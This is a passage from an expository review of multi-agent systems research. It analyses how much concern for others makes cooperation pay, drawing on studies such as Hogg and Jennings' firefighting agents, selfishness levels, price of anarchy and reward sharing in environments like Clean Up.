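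The surprising result may also be due to chance in sampling, because the individual results come from one sample agent. In a uniform population, the six agents' losses add up to the park's total loss, so the average agent loses one-sixth of it. But Hogg and Jennings report that social-tendency agents generally did well as a group. If they also did well when bulldozers were scarce, the sample agent must have lost more land than the others did on average, and its poor result is weak evidence about the weights.

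### Selfish agents among sociable ones

Hogg and Jennings tested how sociable agents cope with exploitation by making 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a group selfish while keeping the pressure on resources constant. Because a quarter of six firebosses is 1.5, the exact number of selfish agents in some of these groups is unclear.

Both selfless and balanced agents lost more land as the share of selfish agents rose. The selfless agents' losses grew faster because they granted every request they could, even when they would have done better to keep the bulldozer. A balanced agent refuses to lend when it would lose more than the borrower would gain.

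The park as a whole also lost more land as selfish agents joined, except that adding a few to a selfless group improved its performance. Selfless agents lend freely but hardly ever ask to borrow, so in an entirely selfless group the bulldozers mostly stay where they are. Selfish agents do ask, and their requests moved bulldozers to where they were more useful. As the number of selfish agents grew further, fewer lenders were left and performance fell again.

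This improvement depended on useful loans outweighing harmful ones in Phoenix, because selfish agents also ask for loans that hurt the lender more than they help the borrower, and selfless agents grant those too. Hogg and Jennings do not claim that the mixture did better than a balanced group, so the result does not show that the mixture was a good design.

In a weighted sum, a larger weight on others makes an agent both more willing to lend and less willing to ask. Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo (1996) had treated asking and lending separately in *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance*. They defined four attitudes, called solitary, parasite, selfish and social, by how self-sufficient an agent was and whether it gave help. Their social agents both sought and gave help. In Phoenix, a selfish agent only seeks help and a selfless agent only gives it, so the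 closest match to a social agent is a balanced one.

Cesta and colleagues found that the social attitude was robust, meaning that a group could tolerate exploiters without endangering the whole system. They also found that self-sufficiency worked better than depending totally on others or exploiting them. Hogg and Jennings considered these results consistent with their own, noting that exploiters lowered the system's performance and did more damage as resources became scarcer.

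These results may agree partly because the tasks are similar. *Coexisting agents* (Cesta and Miceli, 2001) describes an environment in which each agent must do its own task and needs no coordination with others, although agents' willingness to help affects the outcome. Phoenix is much the same, since each fireboss fights the fires in its own region. Neither set of experiments includes tasks that require several agents to act together.

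### Changing the weights during a run

In the first experiments, each agent kept the same weights throughout, however many bulldozers it had and however its neighbours had replied. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, added a controller that adjusted an agent's decisions to its circumstances. The controller used four kinds of information:

- the number of bulldozers the agent had;
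- environmental conditions, such as the speed and direction of the wind;
- whether the fire was low, medium or high risk, judging by its initial size and predicted growth;
- the requests the agent had already made for that fire.

The controller used this information to set the weight on others' utility and to choose which firebosses the agent might ask and which to include in the sum. The agent could save time when bulldozers were scarce by considering only a few firebosses that were likely to lend, and could take everyone into account when there were plenty.

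Hogg and Jennings compared these agents with balanced and selfish ones, which they chose as the best and worst of the earlier types. The agents with controllers lost less land, both individually and as a group, whether there were one, two or three bulldozers. In some settings the individual improvement was almost 50 per cent. Hogg and Jennings do not name the baseline for this figure, so it may be the improvement over the selfish agents. The improvement over the balanced agents would probably be smaller.

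The result shows that using the group's score as a decision rule does not always produce the best group score. Balanced agents ranked their options by the sum of everyone's utility, but agents that sometimes left firebosses out of that sum did better. Hogg and Jennings attribute this partly to agents starting to fight the fire sooner when they had fewer firebosses to consider.

However, the controller could change the weights, the list of possible lenders and the list of agents in the sum all at once. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the weights. A version that kept the weights at 0.5 : 0.5 and only shortened the lists would have separated these effects.

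Firebosses could still waste time asking others that had refused them in earlier fires. To prevent this, Hogg and Jennings added Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. Each fireboss kept an estimate for every other fireboss and updated it after a request, using a reward based on the land the loan would save. The learning rate determined how strongly a new reply changed the estimate. A setting called temperature controlled exploration. A fireboss spread its requests fairly evenly when the temperature was high and mostly asked those with the highest estimates when it was low.

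Learning reduced losses further at every level of resources. A higher learning rate helped most when each agent had one bulldozer, because finding a willing lender quickly mattered more then. Exploring more usually made performance worse, partly because agents tried distant firebosses whose bulldozers took longer to arrive, but a medium amount improved it slightly.

The benefit also depended on the other agents. Groups in which every agent learned did best. A single learner among selfish agents did much worse, and a higher learning rate helped it only slightly, because nobody would lend. The agents learned whom to ask, so this further improvement came from better information about others rather than more concern for them.

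### Helping colleagues and keeping commitments

Other researchers of the time compared social decision rules on different tasks. Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, proposed a "socially responsible" principle and tested it on agents that unloaded lorries at a warehouse. They report that the principle lets both the individual agent and the overall system perform well. Hogg and Jennings objected that the work left out the effect of limited resources. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, added that the work used domain-specific rules and did not vary the environment. An experiment has to vary the environment to show when a concern for others stops being useful.

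In a study presented in 1999, Glass and Grosz looked at agents that could break a commitment to their team. Twelve agents shared 400 tasks a week for a simulated year. Between them, the agents received 250 to 350 outside offers a week, each of which clashed with a task the recipient had agreed to do. These offers paid more on average than the team's tasks. If an agent accepted one, a suitable colleague took over the task if one was free. Otherwise the task went undone. The twelve agents split a cost in either case, but it was higher when the task went undone. Agents that had often defaulted also received less valuable tasks in later weeks.

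Each agent also gave itself "brownie points" for loyalty. If the task was worth β and the offer γ, refusing the offer earned it γ/β points and accepting cost it β²/γ points. It then scored each option as

(1 − w) × income + w × brownie points

Income here means the agent's estimated present and future income. The agent divided its income under each option by the larger of the two incomes, and did the same with the brownie points, so that it could add the two.

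For example, suppose an agent has 200 points and can drop a task worth 50 for an offer worth 100. Refusing would raise its points to 202, and accepting would reduce them to 175. Accepting would also raise its estimated income from 1,000 to 1,050. Accepting then scores (1 − w) + 0.866w, and refusing scores 0.952(1 − w) + w, so the agent accepts only if w is below about 0.26.

Averaging over 30 runs, Glass and Grosz found that a higher w led to fewer defaults and more income from team tasks. Total income, which includes pay from outside offers, peaked at w = 0.3, but the difference from nearby values was within the margin of error. At higher values, agents turned down some offers that would have brought in more than the group would have lost from the default. Defaults also depended on how long the agents expected to work together. Agents that knew which week would be the last defaulted nearly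 three times as often in that week as agents that did not know.

The peak disappeared when the team had two tasks in each time slot instead of ten. Total income was roughly the same for any w from 0.1 to 0.7 and appeared to be highest at w = 0. Glass and Grosz could not explain the sudden change between 0 and 0.1. They still advised against a weight of 0 because agents with that weight defaulted much more often and earned the least from team tasks.

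Loyalty mattered less partly because replacements were available. A default changes total income that week by γ − β − c if nobody can take over the task, where c is the cost that the team shares after a default. If a colleague can take over, the change is γ − c, because the colleague still earns β. With only two tasks in a slot, most of the twelve agents are idle, so a default often adds to total income. *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) reports a later version of the experiment, in which replacements were always available when two-thirds or fewer of the agents had a task in each slot.

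Brownie points measure loyalty to a commitment rather than concern for others' welfare, because they do not depend on whether a replacement is available. An agent using an equally weighted sum would count all of c, instead of only its own twelfth, and would also count what a replacement earned. Hogg and Jennings cite the study's finding that agents did better by balancing group commitment and income. But w is not a sociability weight, so a w of 0.3 can't be compared with the 0.5 : 0.5 of their balanced agents.

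The best w also depended on how the team punished defaults. Grosz and colleagues used 60 agents and 30 outside offers for every 100 tasks, instead of about 75, and they reported 95 per cent confidence intervals. Average individual income was highest at w = 0.1 when the team gave unreliable agents less valuable tasks, as in the earlier study, but at w = 0 when it instead cut their pay for some tasks. With pay cuts, agents also did best when they gave future income much more weight, so the prospect of lower pay may have been enough to keep them loyal.

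In mixed groups under the task-ranking policy, agents without brownie points earned slightly more than agents with them, because the whole group shared the cost when they defaulted. But both types earned more as the proportion of agents with brownie points rose, and a group made up entirely of such agents did better than a group with none.

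## How much concern for others does a situation need?

In the early experiments, the best balance between an agent's own interests and the group's varied with the task, the number of spare agents and the punishment for defaults. The payoffs alone can explain some of this variation. In a small game, one can calculate the minimum concern for others that makes cooperation an agent's best choice without a simulation.

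Consider the donation game when two players use reward exchange, so that each keeps a share s of its reward and passes the rest to the other. A donor pays c but bears only sc of the cost, because the other player absorbs the rest. The other player gains b and passes (1 − s)b back. Donating therefore pays when (1 − s)b is at least sc, which means

s ≤ b / (b + c)

The other player's choice doesn't affect this threshold, because it changes the donor's reward by the same amount whether or not the donor pays. For b = 5, the thresholds are:

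| Cost c | Largest share s an agent can keep | Smallest sociability weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

The smallest sociability weight is c/b, the same rule the lender followed in the bulldozer example. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a threshold that matches this formula. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, each player can keep at most 3/4 of its reward.

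*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) uses the same benefit and costs but a different scale. Its agents divide their concern between their own reward and an average that includes it. To cooperate, an agent must put a weight of at least 2c/(b + c) on the average, which is 0.33, 0.57 or 0.75 for the three costs. These weights represent the same concern for others as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the previous scale.

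Radke and colleagues also consider agents that care only about their own team. Their condition implies that when such an agent doesn't know whether its partner is a teammate, it should cooperate only if the probability that the partner is one is at least 2c/(b + c). If the cost c is 3, the agent should refuse to cooperate with a partner who has an even chance of being a teammate.

### When the problem is trust

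In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and foraging, which is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a version in which hunting together gives each player a payoff of 2 and foraging gives a payoff of 1 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts alone gets less than 1, and they vary how much less. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage. In each, neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

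Suppose a player that hunts alone gets −2. If a selfish player believes its partner will hunt with probability p, it expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75. Concern for the partner lowers this threshold. In the table below, the weights on the two players add up to 1.

| Sociability weight | Value of hunting alone | Value of foraging while the partner hunts | Hunts if p is at least |
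|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |

Hunting alone seems less bad to a player who cares about its partner, because the partner still gets 1. Foraging seems worse, because it might leave the partner to hunt alone. But even a player that values its partner's payoff as much as its own will forage if it is sure that its partner will, because hunting alone would cut the pair's total from 2 to −1. Concern for others therefore makes the better equilibrium, where both hunt, easier to reach, but it doesn't remove the worse one, where both forage.

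Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a general version of this result. Their players choose the best response to their current beliefs, then adjust those beliefs towards what they have just seen. As either player becomes more concerned for the other, both end up hunting from a larger set of starting beliefs. One concerned player is enough to enlarge this set, and that player can benefit too, because its partner learns to hunt. In the donation game, by contrast, a self-interested partner would take the donations without donating in return.

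In simulations of the two-player game, pairs in which one agent cared about the other did almost as well as pairs in which both did. The effect was less reliable in groups of five. When four agents each played only with a fifth, central agent, making the central agent care about the others greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single agent who cared about the others had little influence.

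Concern helped least in a "weak-link" game, where each agent chooses an effort level and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. Even groups made up entirely of concerned agents coordinated poorly. If every agent puts in an effort of 2, an agent that raises its effort to 3 lowers its own payoff and helps nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to raise its effort.

### Schelling diagrams

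An environment that unfolds over hundreds of steps has no payoff table, but researchers can build a rough substitute called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. They choose one behaviour to represent cooperation and another to represent defection, then run groups with every possible mixture of the two. The diagram plots the average payoffs from cooperating and from defecting as separate lines against the number of other agents that cooperate.

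Guo and colleagues give the conditions that the lines must meet in a social dilemma. Agents must get a higher reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a cooperator must get a higher reward when everyone else cooperates than when the others defect. Defectors must also get a higher reward than cooperators either when few others cooperate, which they call fear, or when many do, which they call greed.

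In the donation game, the line for defection is always higher by c, so both fear and greed are present. In the stag hunt above, the lines cross. When the partner forages, foraging pays 1 and hunting pays −2, but when the partner hunts, hunting pays 2 and foraging pays 1. This game has fear without greed, so changing what the players expect of each other can be enough to solve it. It would not count as a dilemma under Willis and colleagues' stricter 2025 definition, because a lone hunter lowers the group's total.

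Willis and colleagues drew these diagrams for three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, running 225 episodes for each mixture:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when fewer remain, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers.
- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while the river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns nothing directly.
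- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives the eater 1, a green one gives all five agents 0.4 each, and a blue one gives 3 to be shared by everyone except the eater.

Commons Harvest was a clear dilemma because defecting always gave the individual a higher reward, while each additional cooperator raised the total reward. Clean Up was also a dilemma, and its total reward jumped when a second agent cooperated because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

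Externality Mushrooms failed the test, although its design seems to reward selfishness. The total was highest with one defector, and agents generally did better by cooperating. When an agent eats a mushroom, more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when others eat the new ones. The "defectors" had not discovered this during training and were harming themselves as well as the group.

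A Schelling diagram compares only the two behaviours that the researchers chose. A more skilful defector or a more careful cooperator could change the plotted payoffs, so the diagram is better evidence about those two behaviours than about all the behaviours the environment allows.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much concern a game needs by adding a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple that makes some outcome with the highest total a Nash equilibrium. To find it, one starts from such an outcome and considers each change that would benefit the player making it. The multiple must be at least

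(the player's gain) / (the fall in the group's total)

In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 2, a player that stops donating gains 2 and lowers the total by 3, so the selfishness level is 2/3. The player's own payoff is then weighted by 1 + 2/3 and the other's by 2/3, which gives the same sociability weight of 0.4 as before. The stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because mutual hunting is already an equilibrium.

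The effect of group size depends on who benefits from cooperation and on how one measures concern. Suppose again that a donation costs 2. It may give 5 to one other agent or, as in Apt and Schäfer's many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, 5 to every other agent.

| Who gains 5 | Number of agents | Largest share s | Smallest sociability weight | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent | 2 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
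| One other agent | 6 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Every other agent | 6 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

If only one agent gains, agents in a larger group don't need more concern for each individual. But they must give away more of their rewards, because the donor gets back only a fifth of what the recipient passes on. If everyone gains, a little concern for each of five agents is enough.

In a public goods game, a larger group makes cooperation harder. Players put money into a fund, which grows by a factor r, and then divide it equally. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1) for n players. If the fund doubles (r = 2), the level is 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten, because each contributor gets back less of its own contribution in the larger group.

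The selfishness level is infinite for some games. In Matching Pennies, one player always wins what the other loses, so their total payoff is always 0 and adding any multiple of it to each player's payoff changes nothing. Apt and Schäfer also find infinite levels for a tragedy of the commons and for two standard models of competing firms.

A simple commons shows how this can happen. Two herders graze amounts x and y. The first earns x(1 − x − y) and the second earns y(1 − x − y). Their total earnings are highest, at 0.25, when they graze 0.5 between them. If each grazes 0.25 and one then adds 0.01, that herder gains 0.0024 and the total falls by 0.0001, so the ratio of gain to loss is 24. If the herder adds only 0.001, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so no finite multiple is enough.

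Yet even partial concern for others closes most of the gap to the best total in this example. Two selfish herders reach 89 per cent of that total, two with a sociability weight of 0.5 reach 98 per cent, and two with equal weights can reach all of it. The infinite selfishness level here means that nothing short of equal weights gives exactly the best result, which may not matter to a designer who would accept 98 per cent.

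### The self-interest level

The self-interest level is the largest share s of their own rewards that agents can keep under reward exchange while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. This is a stricter test than Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which requires only that one good outcome be an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues (2023) describe a stag hunt with a self-interest level of 2/3 and a selfishness level of 0. The two measures differ here because players who expect others not to hunt the stag need an extra reason to hunt it themselves.

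Agents can often keep more of their own reward and still gain by helping each other if they share selectively. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, where each can give up 1 unit of reward to give the next player 3. If each player divides the share it gives away equally between the other two, it can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If it shares only with the player who helps it, it can keep 3/4, because none of its reward goes to a player who cannot help it.

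Willis and colleagues (2025) estimate the level for environments without a payoff table by training agents. Their method applies to Markov games, in which the state changes depending on everyone's actions. They first train a single agent, then add others one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent keeps all its reward during this stage. They then lower s in steps and continue training. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test harder, because agents that cooperate at a given s must have moved away from a bad equilibrium.

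They repeat the training five times from different random starting points and find the value of s with the highest average group return. The self-interest level is the largest s whose average group return is not significantly worse than this maximum, according to a test that compares several averages with a single reference.

| Environment | Estimated self-interest level | Equivalent sociability weight |
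|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | At least 0.29 but below 0.33 | Above 0.33 and up to 0.4 |
| Clean Up | At least 0.25 but below 0.29 | Above 0.4 and up to 0.5 |

In Commons Harvest, average group return rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept a third of their reward to 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, average group return rose more gradually, from 4,173 when agents kept 29% to 4,613 when they kept 25%. In one recorded Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

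The difference between the two environments is less certain than it looks in the table. Willis and colleagues treated a result as significantly worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for Clean Up at 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same estimated range as Commons Harvest. The estimates also depend on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had trained alone, and so had not learned to compete, could learn to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the estimated level.

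### How more concern can make things worse

Concern beyond the thresholds described so far can hold a group in a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would leave. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three players, who can be pictured as drivers.

Each driver has its own main road and its own lane. The delay on a main road is 1.5 minutes per driver using it, and the delay on a lane is 1 minute per driver using it. A driver's short route uses its own road and lane. Its long route uses the other two main roads and one of the other lanes, a different one for each driver.

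| Drivers on their short route | Total delay in minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 7.5 |

The short route is quicker for a driver whatever the others do, so selfish drivers all take it and reach the lowest total delay. Suppose instead that three considerate drivers all start on their long routes. If one switched, it would cut its own delay from 7 minutes to 6.5 but add a minute to the others' combined delay. With a sociability weight above 0.5, switching alone does more harm than good by each driver's own weights, so all three stay. Their total delay is then 13.5 minutes longer than if they all took the short route.

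The price of anarchy measures how bad such equilibria can be. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the lowest total. In games with payoffs instead of costs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues give each agent an altruism level α, so that it puts weight α on the group's total cost and 1 − α on its own cost. When the group's cost is the sum of individual costs, α equals the sociability weight, because the sum already includes the agent's own cost.

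They compare four kinds of game and credit the formulas for the two kinds of congestion game to earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues. The table gives the largest possible price of anarchy when all agents have the same α.

| Kind of game | Formula | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion: delays rise in a straight line with the number of users | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
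| Symmetric single-resource congestion: the same, but each agent picks one resource from a common list | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Cost sharing: users of a facility split its fixed cost | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | No limit |
| Valid utility games: extra resources bring diminishing returns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cost-sharing result occurs because concern for each other can keep agents paying for an expensive facility. Suppose two agents evenly share a facility that costs 3 when another would cost 1. A selfish agent leaves, because paying 1 alone is cheaper than paying 1.5. But leaving would add 1.5 to the other agent's bill. An agent that gives the other's costs a weight of 0.5 counts that as 0.75, more than the 0.5 it would save, so it stays.

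In valid utility games, each agent's payoff is at least what it adds to the group. The bound stays at 2 however much the agents care about each other, because sometimes no single move changes the total. For example, one agent can cover either of two sites, while a second can cover only the first site or do nothing. If the first agent is at the first site, the second adds nothing by joining it, and the first adds nothing by moving to the other site, so the group may cover one site when it could cover two.

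Concern helps in the single-resource games because an altruistic agent moves when it sees a better place for itself. This holds only when each agent makes a definite choice. If ten agents each choose at random among ten identical roads, where the delay on a road equals its number of users, the expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each takes a different road. Chen and colleagues show that choosing at random remains an equilibrium at every level of altruism. As the numbers of agents and roads grow equally, the ratio of the two delays approaches 2.

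These figures are limits over a whole class of games, so they don't predict what happens in any particular one. The worst game can also differ for each α, so the rise from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that agents in a given road network lose more time as they become more considerate. With the delays above, the drivers' price of anarchy is 1 for any weight below 0.5 and 2.8 for any weight from 0.5 to 1.

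The price of anarchy also doesn't reflect how likely agents are to reach the worst equilibrium. Suppose the three drivers care equally about everyone, choose their first routes by coin flip, and then reconsider one at a time in random order. They get stuck on the long routes a quarter of the time and otherwise reach the best outcome. Their average total delay is about 10.9 minutes, or 1.45 times the minimum, compared with 2.8 times in the worst case.

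The best equilibrium may improve as agents become more altruistic, even as the worst deteriorates. Chen and colleagues measure the best equilibrium with the price of stability, which compares it with the optimum. In linear congestion games, the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as agents become fully altruistic. The upper bound also falls to 1 in cost-sharing games.

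The size of the loss under selfish play does not determine how much concern for others agents need to avoid it. Apt and Schäfer show that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, there is a game with both. In their construction, the selfishness level depends on how much a player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, and the price of stability depends on how little both players get if neither cooperates. A designer can therefore face a very inefficient equilibrium that a small weight on others would fix, or a slightly inefficient one that takes nearly equal weights to fix.

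## Do learning agents do best when they share all rewards?

Payoffs determine how much concern for others makes cooperation worthwhile, but a learning agent still has to discover that it is. Sharing all rewards can make this harder, leaving agents with less than if they had kept part of their own. Training every agent on the group return removes any conflict between its interests and the group's, but it also makes each agent's reward depend mostly on what the others do. An agent may then struggle to tell whether its own actions helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

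### The bar problem

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) asks which individual rewards would lead learning agents to produce a good result for the whole system. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compares three such rewards in a version of W. Brian Arthur's bar problem.

Every week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest when x is 6. Because seven nights with six visitors each would need only 42 agents, the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

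Each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward it would get on each night and increasingly picks the night with the highest estimate. Wolpert and colleagues tried three rewards:

- The equal split divides each night's value among that night's visitors.
- The group reward gives every agent the total value of all seven nights.
- The marginal-contribution reward gives an agent the group's total minus what that total would have been without the agent.

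| Reward | Average total value around week 2,000 | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.25 | Spread evenly over the week |
| Group reward | 6.01 | In between |
| Marginal contribution | 13.05 | The best arrangement |

To see why, suppose the agents are in the best arrangement, and one on the crowded night considers moving to a night with six visitors.

| Reward | If it stays | If it moves |
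|---|---|---|
| Equal split | About 0 | 0.31 |
| Group reward | 13.24 | 13.22 |
| Marginal contribution | About 0 | −0.03 |

Under the equal split, the agent and others on the crowded night move, breaking up the good arrangement. The group reward and the marginal-contribution reward both favour staying by the same margin, because the total without the agent is the same whichever night it chooses. But under the group reward, that margin is only 0.2 per cent of what the agent receives, and a single other agent trying a different night can change the total by as much. The marginal-contribution reward cancels out the effect of whatever happens on the other nights.

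Agents trained on the group reward reached the best arrangement after 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the marginal-contribution reward, so the 6.01 at week 2,000 reflects slow learning. Under the equal split, results got worse over time. The agents learned well enough, but what they learned was bad for the group, even though their individual rewards added up to the group's total.

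### What a marginal contribution measures

A smaller example shows some limits of this reward. Suppose four agents share an orchard that bears fruit only if at least one of them cleans a nearby river. When the orchard bears fruit, each agent that picks gathers 4 apples.

| Cleaners | Pickers | Total apples | Contribution of each cleaner | Contribution of each picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | – | 0 |
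| 1 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

With one cleaner, the marginal contributions add up to 24 apples, but the group has only 12. They therefore can't be used to divide the harvest, though they work as a training signal. With two cleaners, each has a marginal contribution of zero, because the other would keep the river clean alone. Each has a reason to start picking, but if both switch at once, the apples stop growing. The reward measures the value of an agent's action given what the others are doing, but it doesn't coordinate changes among agents.

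The example also shows why learning from a common reward takes more trials in a larger group. Suppose that luck makes each picker's haul vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. To learn whether its 4 apples make a difference, an agent must detect them in the group's total. The number of trials this takes grows in proportion to the size of the group. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent would have to try each option about 8 times in a group of four pickers and about 200 times in a group of a hundred.

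### Self, team and system

Marginal contributions require someone to work out what would have happened without each agent. A simpler remedy is to share less. In the "credo" model of Radke and colleagues, each agent's training reward is

R = ψ × (own reward) + φ × (team average) + ω × (system average)

The three weights add up to 1, and both averages include the agent itself.

In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 agents in five teams of five met random partners and could see which team each partner belonged to. Agents that cared only about themselves defected, while those that cared only about the system average cooperated with everyone. No other weights could do better, because mutual cooperation gives the highest possible total in this game.

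More surprisingly, when cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, the team-focused agents cooperated with their teammates and with almost all outsiders. In any single game, cooperating with an outsider loses the team 1 with no gain. Radke and colleagues suspect that sharing made rewards steadier and that good experiences with teammates encouraged cooperation in general. Learning can thus produce either more or less cooperation than an agent's reward favours.

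The result was different in Clean Up, the game with the polluted river and the apple orchard. Six agents in three teams of two learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations of weights and repeated each one eight times. The table shows four of these combinations.

| Self, team, system | Average reward | Typical division of labour |
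|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

A little self-interest raised the average reward by 33 per cent over full sharing, and a strong focus on teams raised it by 30 per cent. Purely self-interested agents did worst. The agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the system average still gave others' rewards considerable weight. Because the system average includes the agent's own reward, that reward had a total weight of 1/3 and each other agent's had a weight of 2/15. The ratio of the two gives a sociability weight of 0.4.

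The fully sharing agents were trained to maximize the average reward shown in the table. They would have earned more by behaving like the second group, but they got stuck with too many cleaners.

The divisions of labour come from one typical run for each setting. The four pickers gathered about 600 apples each, which would average 400 per agent. That is well above 305.5, so some of the other runs presumably went worse. Part of the gain may therefore come from agents finding a good division of labour more often.

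Radke and colleagues also report high equality in the best groups, but they measure it after the agents have shared their rewards. If four agents pick 600 apples each and two pick none, the equality score is 0.67 before sharing and 0.93 after sharing with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Under full sharing, the score is always 1, no matter who picks the apples.

The best weights also depend on the task, which a designer may not understand in advance. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let each agent adjust its own weights in steps of 0.2 while it learned to play Clean Up. In preliminary tests, agents that started with poor weights moved to better ones and improved the group's result.

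### How large should a team be?

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, explains why some sharing helps but too much hurts. A lone cleaner earns nothing while it cleans, so it has trouble learning that cleaning is useful. With teammates, it receives a share of the reward for any apples they pick at that moment. If each teammate has a 10 per cent chance of picking an apple at any step, the cleaner gets some reward at 10 per cent of steps with one teammate, 27 per cent with three and 99 per cent with fifty.

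By then, however, the reward depends little on what the cleaner did. When a team averages its rewards, the average varies less as the team grows, and every action seems to earn about the same. Multiplying the rewards by a constant would make them larger again, but it would magnify the variation caused by teammates just as much.

In the simplest experiment, agents moved among four places. One gave rewards, but only after an agent had visited a second, and the other two were useless. A lone agent got 25 per cent of the highest possible reward. A pair got 67 per cent, which was close to the practical limit because about a third of all moves were random. Larger teams strayed further from the best behaviour and spent too much time at the place that made rewards available, much as the fully sharing agents in Clean Up cleaned too much.

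In Clean Up, teams of two or four did best, with half the members cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them covered the same stretch of river. Teams of two to four also did best in Neural MMO, a large simulated world where the agents had to gather both food and water.

In the Clean Up and Neural MMO experiments, the team was the whole population, so the results mix the effect of sharing rewards among more agents with the effect of putting more agents on the same map. The average could fall simply because there were fewer apples for each agent. The measure used with the four places avoids this problem by comparing each team with the best possible result for its size. The credo experiment avoids it by keeping the population at six.

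*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated drone networks, where individually rewarded drones learned faster and performed better than drones with a shared reward. It attributes the gap to each drone's contribution becoming less clear as more drones joined. The gap was smaller where rewards were easy to obtain. But individual rewards can replace shared ones only if they already direct each agent towards the group's goal. In Clean Up they don't, because agents get no individual reward for cleaning.

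### Nine environments compared

Guo and colleagues provide the broadest test of how much to share. Their nine SocialJax environments include Clean Up, Mushrooms and three versions of Commons Harvest. The apples in Harvest Open are accessible to everyone. Harvest Closed has two rooms with one entrance each, which an agent can guard, and Harvest Partnership has two entrances to each room, so guarding takes two agents. The others are:

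- Coins, where any coin gives the collector 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2;
- Coop Mining, where an agent can mine iron alone for 1, or join one to three others in mining gold for 8 each;
- Gift Refinement, where giving away a token triples it, up to twice;
- Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, where agents collect tokens for cooperation or defection and then play each other.

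Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO on individual rewards, on a common reward and on three levels of reward exchange. They describe each level by its sociability weight, which they call a ratio. A ratio of 0 means individual rewards and a ratio of 1 means a common reward. For n agents, the share that each one keeps is

s = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × ratio)

In Clean Up, which has seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 therefore means keeping a quarter of one's reward.

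They measured how much sharing each environment needs by taking the smallest ratio that gave at least 95 per cent of the best average return.

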